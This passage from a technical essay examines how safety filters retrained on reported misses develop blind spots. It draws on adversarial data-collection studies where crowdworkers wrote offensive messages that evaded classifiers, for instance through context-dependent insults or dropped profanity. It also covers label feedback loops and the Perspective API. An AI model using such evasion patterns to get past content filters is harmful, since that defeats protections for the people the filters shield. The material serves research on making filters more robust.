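| After round 5 | 4 | 116 | 88.0% | 17 | 98.1% |
| Same filter, half the harm now indirect | 2 | 290 | 70.8% | 38 | 94.9% |

After five rounds, the filter misses 0.5% of blunt messages and 58% of indirect ones. The team learns of 65% fewer misses a day, but actual misses have fallen by only 40%.

The last row shows what happens if senders adapt. The service still carries 1,000 harmful messages a day, but half of them are now indirect. Recall drops to 70.8%, well below the 80% that the original filter managed on the old mix. Apparent recall is 94.9%, which is still higher than before the first retraining. (The retraining wasn't wasted. On the new mix, the original filter would have caught only 57.5%.)

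The shift in what people send reduces recall the most. Without it, recall in this calculation never falls, although the indirect miss rate would take 43 rounds to reach the 5% at which the blunt one started. The unequal reporting rates also reduce recall. If users reported 25% of both kinds of miss, the team would still start with 50 known misses a day, but recall would reach 89.7% after five rounds and fall only to 78.2% after the shift. The choice of one half matters less. Even if each round removed the whole fraction $d$, recall after the shift would be 79.5%.

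The calculation also leaves out lost detections. If each new filter passes a fraction $\lambda$ of the harmful messages that its predecessor caught, the miss rate no longer heads for zero but settles at

$$m^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+d/2}$$

With a loss of 1% per round, this is 2.6% for blunt messages and 13.8% for indirect ones. The same amount of forgetting does more lasting damage to the classifier's ability to detect indirect messages, which people rarely report.

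### When the filter's decisions determine the labels

A feedback loop arises when a system's decisions affect its later inputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by what the decision changes: who uses the system, what those people are like, what the system can observe about them, the outcome, or the data for the next model. A system can have several of these loops at once.

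Each round of retraining repeats the selective labels problem, because the current filter affects which messages are reviewed and used to train the next one. At the invented service after five rounds, indirect messages make up 20% of all harm but less than 10% of what the filter flags, so the reviewed flags give the next filter mostly examples of blunt messages.

Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, this loop disappears if examples enter the training data regardless of the classifier's decision. A random audit does this for the messages it samples, and random exploration does the same before delivery. Both weaken the loop only to the extent that the sampled messages have weight in training.

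The gap between apparent and true recall is a poor warning sign. In the table, it narrows from 14 points to 10 over the five rounds, even though users report a shrinking share of the misses. The ratio of actual to known misses is more informative, rising from 4 to almost 7, and to nearly 8 after senders adapt. To calculate it, the team needs an audit estimate of all misses, preferably one for each kind of harm.

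Reporting can also decline because of the filter. Pagan and colleagues describe how non-native speakers stop using speech recognition that works badly for them, so later training data contains even less of their speech. People who receive indirect threats might likewise stop reporting them if reviewers keep closing their reports. The number of known misses would then fall even though the filter had not improved.

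### When people change what they send

After a block, a sender may stop making threats, as the service wants, or may make the same threat in different words, which changes only the text the filter receives.

Between 2019 and 2021, language researchers ran experiments that resemble this second response. They paid people to write examples that a model got wrong, retrained the model on those examples and asked for more.

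In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that it would let through. They could score up to five points a session, with two attempts at each point. In each round, the researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, then retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. The average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6.

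The workers also adapted. When people wrote offensive messages without having to beat a classifier, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. Among successful attacks, the share was 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to write the next message, and the average score went back up to 2.89. One worker wrote about following a dream of not working in a gas station, which is insulting only because the other person in the conversation works in one. The classifier judged each message alone, so it couldn't detect the insult, however many rounds of single messages it had trained on.

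On the original Wikipedia comments, the retrained classifier's recall rose from 82% to 86%, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. The researchers had tuned its threshold on the attack data, which may explain part of the change. Of the messages that workers submitted in the third round, 64.9% got past the original classifier but not the latest one, and only 0.8% got past the latest but not the original.

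In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) retrained a hate speech classifier over four rounds, using 20 trained annotators. They trained the first version on about 469,000 entries from public datasets. The annotators then wrote about 41,000 new entries, both hateful and harmless, to fool successive versions. From the second round on, half of the entries were existing ones with small edits that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target of an attack from a minority to the local council.

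The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. The results look worse when the two kinds of error are measured separately.

| Round | All entries that fooled the classifier | Harmless entries flagged | Hateful entries passed | Subtle hostility passed | Threats passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 64.6% | 49.2% | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 2 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% | 18.4% |
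| 3 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 44.5% | 18.3% |

The miss rate on hateful entries stopped falling after the second round, and all later improvement came from fewer false alarms. The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries, but the number of entries in round one fits the version given here. Subtle hostility remained much harder to catch than threats, just as indirect messages remain harder to catch at the invented service.

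These rates understate the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. On a fixed test set from the fourth round, the first classifier had a macro F1 score of 61 and the last one had 76. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results. Some of the remaining errors may be disputed labels, since agreement among the people checking the entries fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 means perfect agreement).

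Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of test cases for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60% to 95%. HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because annotators in the second round followed suggestions that targeted similar weaknesses. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 near-identical entries in the two datasets.

A later German project, *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024), got similar results. Each of its four rounds used a different way of finding errors: free writing, translated English attacks, newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged, and small edits that reversed the label. Macro F1 rose by 18 to 20 points on attacks and on the German version of HateCheck, but fell slightly on ordinary web data.

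They also tested adding 800 examples from a single round. The newspaper sentences were nearly all false alarms, and adding them alone cut recall on direct threats in HateCheck from 93.6% to 66.5%. Adding the edited examples alone cut it to 55.7%. With 800 examples drawn from all four rounds, recall was 86.5%, and with the whole collection it returned to its original level. A team that retrains mainly on last month's largest batch of complaints could cause a similar drop without seeing it in its overall results.

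### Whether many rounds help on ordinary material

A classifier can become harder to fool without becoming better at ordinary cases. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The task, which was unrelated to safety, was to find the answer to a question in a short Wikipedia passage. Workers wrote questions about passages from a shared pool. Some earned a bonus for questions that fooled one of two models, and the rest wrote questions without a model. The researchers matched the datasets so that each passage contributed the same number of questions to each.

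After one round, training on the questions that had fooled a model usually improved results on other adversarial tests. One model scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the same model trained on ordinary questions. But across 12 other datasets, this training typically made results worse.

Another of their comparisons is even closer to retraining on misses. They trained a model called BERT separately on three sets of about 11,300 questions each and tested it on ordinary questions. After training on ordinary questions, it answered 68.6% exactly right. After training on a random selection of questions that workers had written to fool it, whether or not they succeeded, it answered 62.4% exactly right. Training only on the successful ones gave 47.5%, though this figure varied a lot between runs. So the failed attempts were useful training data, which a set made only of misses leaves out.

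Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20 on the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. To keep this affordable, they used only ten passages and collected 550 statements per round. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

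Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After that it added little, and the data written against the updated model gave better results. By round 20, the model trained on this adversarial data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People were 93.2% accurate. The adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value.

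These results qualify the earlier finding. Many rounds helped on non-adversarial statements, but only when the statements were about the same ten passages. On two test sets with other material, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model. A filter for one narrow subject, such as weapons-related requests, may therefore gain more from repeated attacks than a filter for every kind of abuse.

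The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards, and the attackers were paid workers. Karne's 2026 retraining of Qwen3Guard covered only one round, but it suggests that newer filters have the same problem, because training the filter on indirect requests also made it flag harmless requests that were phrased indirectly.

Two measures could weaken the loop. Dinan and colleagues showed their workers a verdict after every attempt, which is ideal for an attacker. A service that responds more slowly, or doesn't reveal which message triggered a block, makes it harder to work out what its filter catches, but is less fair to people it blocks by mistake. The team can also train on several kinds of rewording at once, as the mixed German data suggests, instead of waiting for senders to find them one by one.

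A fixed test set can't reveal that senders are adapting, because its messages never change. The team needs to track the mix of harm in successive random audits, and could also have reviewers read a sample of what people send in the days after a block.

### When blocking changes the outcome on record

Some teams label text by its consequences, such as a complaint or a hacked account, instead of asking a reviewer to judge it. When the classifier blocks a harmful text, those consequences don't occur, so the team has no evidence that the block was correct.

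Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in medicine in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In their simplest example, a risk assessment for influenza leads to widespread vaccination, so few people fall ill. A new assessment based on those records may then suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

Suppose a certain kind of message leads to a complaint 80% of the time if the service delivers it. The service holds back a share of these messages equal to the filter's score, and trains each new filter only on the latest complaints. The first filter learns a score of 0.80, so the service delivers only 20% of the messages, and complaints fall to 16% of all the messages. The next filter therefore gives a score of 0.16, and the service delivers most of the messages again. The scores over five rounds are 0.80, 0.16, 0.67, 0.26 and 0.59, and they settle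 at about 0.44. Each filter fits its own data perfectly, but after the first round none gives the true 80% risk that a delivered message leads to a complaint.

In general, if $\rho_e$ is the score in round $e$, the next one is

$$\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$$

The function $h$ slopes downwards because a higher score leads to more intervention and so to less recorded harm. Exactly one score reproduces itself after retraining. If the response to the score is gentle enough, the scores settle at that score. If the slope there is $-1$ or steeper, they generally end up alternating between two values. The slope in the invented case is $-0.8$. In the extreme case, a filter holds back everything above 0.5. It would score these messages at 0.80 and stop them all. Because there would then be no complaints, retraining would lower the score to 0, the filter would deliver them all, and the cycle would repeat.

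Liley and colleagues also prove that a better way of fitting the model can produce worse predictions once people act on the scores. A team that judges updates by recorded outcomes might therefore reject an improvement.

Content filters can mostly avoid this loop, because reviewers can judge stored messages by their text, whether or not anyone received them. The loop remains for labels based on complaints, arrests or account histories. Liley and colleagues discuss remedies including modelling the intervention explicitly and keeping a hold-out group that receives no intervention. A hold-out group is reasonable for spam, but using one for threats would mean knowingly delivering them.

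To check for the loop, the team can have every version of the filter score the same stored messages. Large swings in the scores between versions, with no change in policy, suggest that the filters are learning from their own effects.

### When a model's labels return as training data

A team short of labels may assume that any message that passed the filter and wasn't reported is harmless. At the invented service, this would add 140 indirect threats a day to the training data as harmless examples and only 60 as harmful ones, 40 from flags and 20 from reports. The next filter would learn from the last one's misses that most indirect threats are acceptable.

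Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when training on a model's own labels remains stable. In their setup, each round adds $m$ new examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the current model, and the next model trains on all the data so far. They illustrate the danger with photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds labelled as nurses and one third as doctors, with no visible difference between the two groups. A model that always gives the more likely label will call every new person a nurse. If its labels double the dataset, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses is less accurate, but keeps the share at 67%.

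The property that matters is what they call uniform faithfulness. Take some statistic of the labels, such as the share that are harmful. A training method is faithful with error $\delta$ if, for any training labels on the same kind of inputs, the expected difference between that statistic in the training data and in the model's outputs is at most $\delta$. If that error doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total drift from the human labels is never more than

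$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds follow. With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels per round, an error of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 10.

Well-calibrated scores aren't enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose 40% of a group of ambiguous messages are harmful, and the filter correctly gives each one a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels them all harmless, so the share labeled harmful is zero instead of 40%. A team that has to train on model labels could use the scores as labels, which would preserve the 40% rate.

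The limit also assumes that the human labels come from a random sample and that the inputs don't change. The first assumption fails if people review only flagged messages, and the second fails if senders adapt to the classifier.

In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, drift was small for a simple image classifier but rapid for the gender labels from a model that describes what people in pictures are doing. They also found that retraining an image classifier on the growing dataset could make it both more accurate and more biased, so measuring accuracy alone may not reveal the bias.

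Using more human labels in each round weakens the feedback loop. To check for the loop, the team can have people and the model label the same random sample every round, then compare the share each labels harmful for each kind of message.

### The Perspective API as labeller, filter and judge

The Perspective API shows how one classifier can be both the test and the thing being tested. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores how toxic a text is, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw plans to shut it down at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it.

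Researchers used the classifier's scores as training labels for other toxicity classifiers, then tested those classifiers against its scores or benchmarks it had labelled. In 29 of the papers, they used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. In another 61, they used it to evaluate language models.

A model that inherits Perspective's errors scores well on a test with the same errors. Earlier studies found that Perspective flagged too much African-American English and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed implicit hate. It once gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A classifier that learned to ignore the Hindi word would not lose points on a test graded by Perspective.

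The standard for toxicity also changed as Jigsaw retrained the model, and Jigsaw did not publish version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The ranking of 37 language models on one toxicity benchmark changed too.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that this circular use amplified Perspective's errors. They have good evidence for the individual errors, but they didn't measure how much the errors grew from one generation of models to the next. They acknowledge that the claim of amplification rests on qualitative evidence and the literature review.

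A filter team can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by using one model to find misses, label them and grade the retrained filter. People who haven't seen that model's scores should label at least the test set. The team should also save each model version's scores on a fixed set of messages, so that it can tell whether the traffic or the model has changed. Hartmann and colleagues have done this for Perspective by releasing its scores for 5.9 million texts.

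### Filtering a training corpus again and again

Developers of language models also filter the text they train on. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing this repeatedly. A developer would train a model on a collection of documents, have it score each document against written rules, remove the worst, train a new model on the rest and repeat. The paper has no experiments, but it gives a simple argument. If each pass removes a share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after $n$ passes is

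$$(1-p)^n$$

At 50% per pass, five passes would leave about 3%.

The assumption that each pass removes a constant share of the remaining harmful documents is weak, for the same reason as at the invented service. Suppose a collection has 800 blunt harmful documents and 200 indirect ones, and each pass removes 80% of the remaining blunt ones and 10% of the remaining indirect ones. The first pass removes 66% of the harmful documents, the second removes 43% of those left, the third 22% and the fourth 13%. About 132 remain after four passes, but the formula with $p$ fixed at 66% predicts 13. Young expects diminishing returns of this kind and argues, reasonably, that a second pass can still be worthwhile.

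The process must eventually stop, because it only removes documents. At that point, the latest model flags none of the documents it was trained on. This does little to guarantee that they are harmless, since the model may fail to recognise some kinds of harm. Models trained on cleaner text might also become worse at recognising harmful text. Young thinks overtly harmful documents would still stand out as unusual, but nobody has tested this in the paper's setting.

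The paper also claims that the number of documents that are both useful and harmful limits how much useful text can be lost. But the proof doesn't account for false alarms. A filter that removes harmless chemistry textbooks loses useful text even if no document in the collection is both useful and harmful.

Young suggests that people check the final collection by reading a random sample of it, which is easier than inspecting a model's internals. This is the right measurement because it doesn't depend on the judgement of any model in the retraining loop. But by the rule of three, finding nothing harmful in a sample of 10,000 documents from a collection of a billion would still be consistent with about 300,000 harmful ones in the whole collection.
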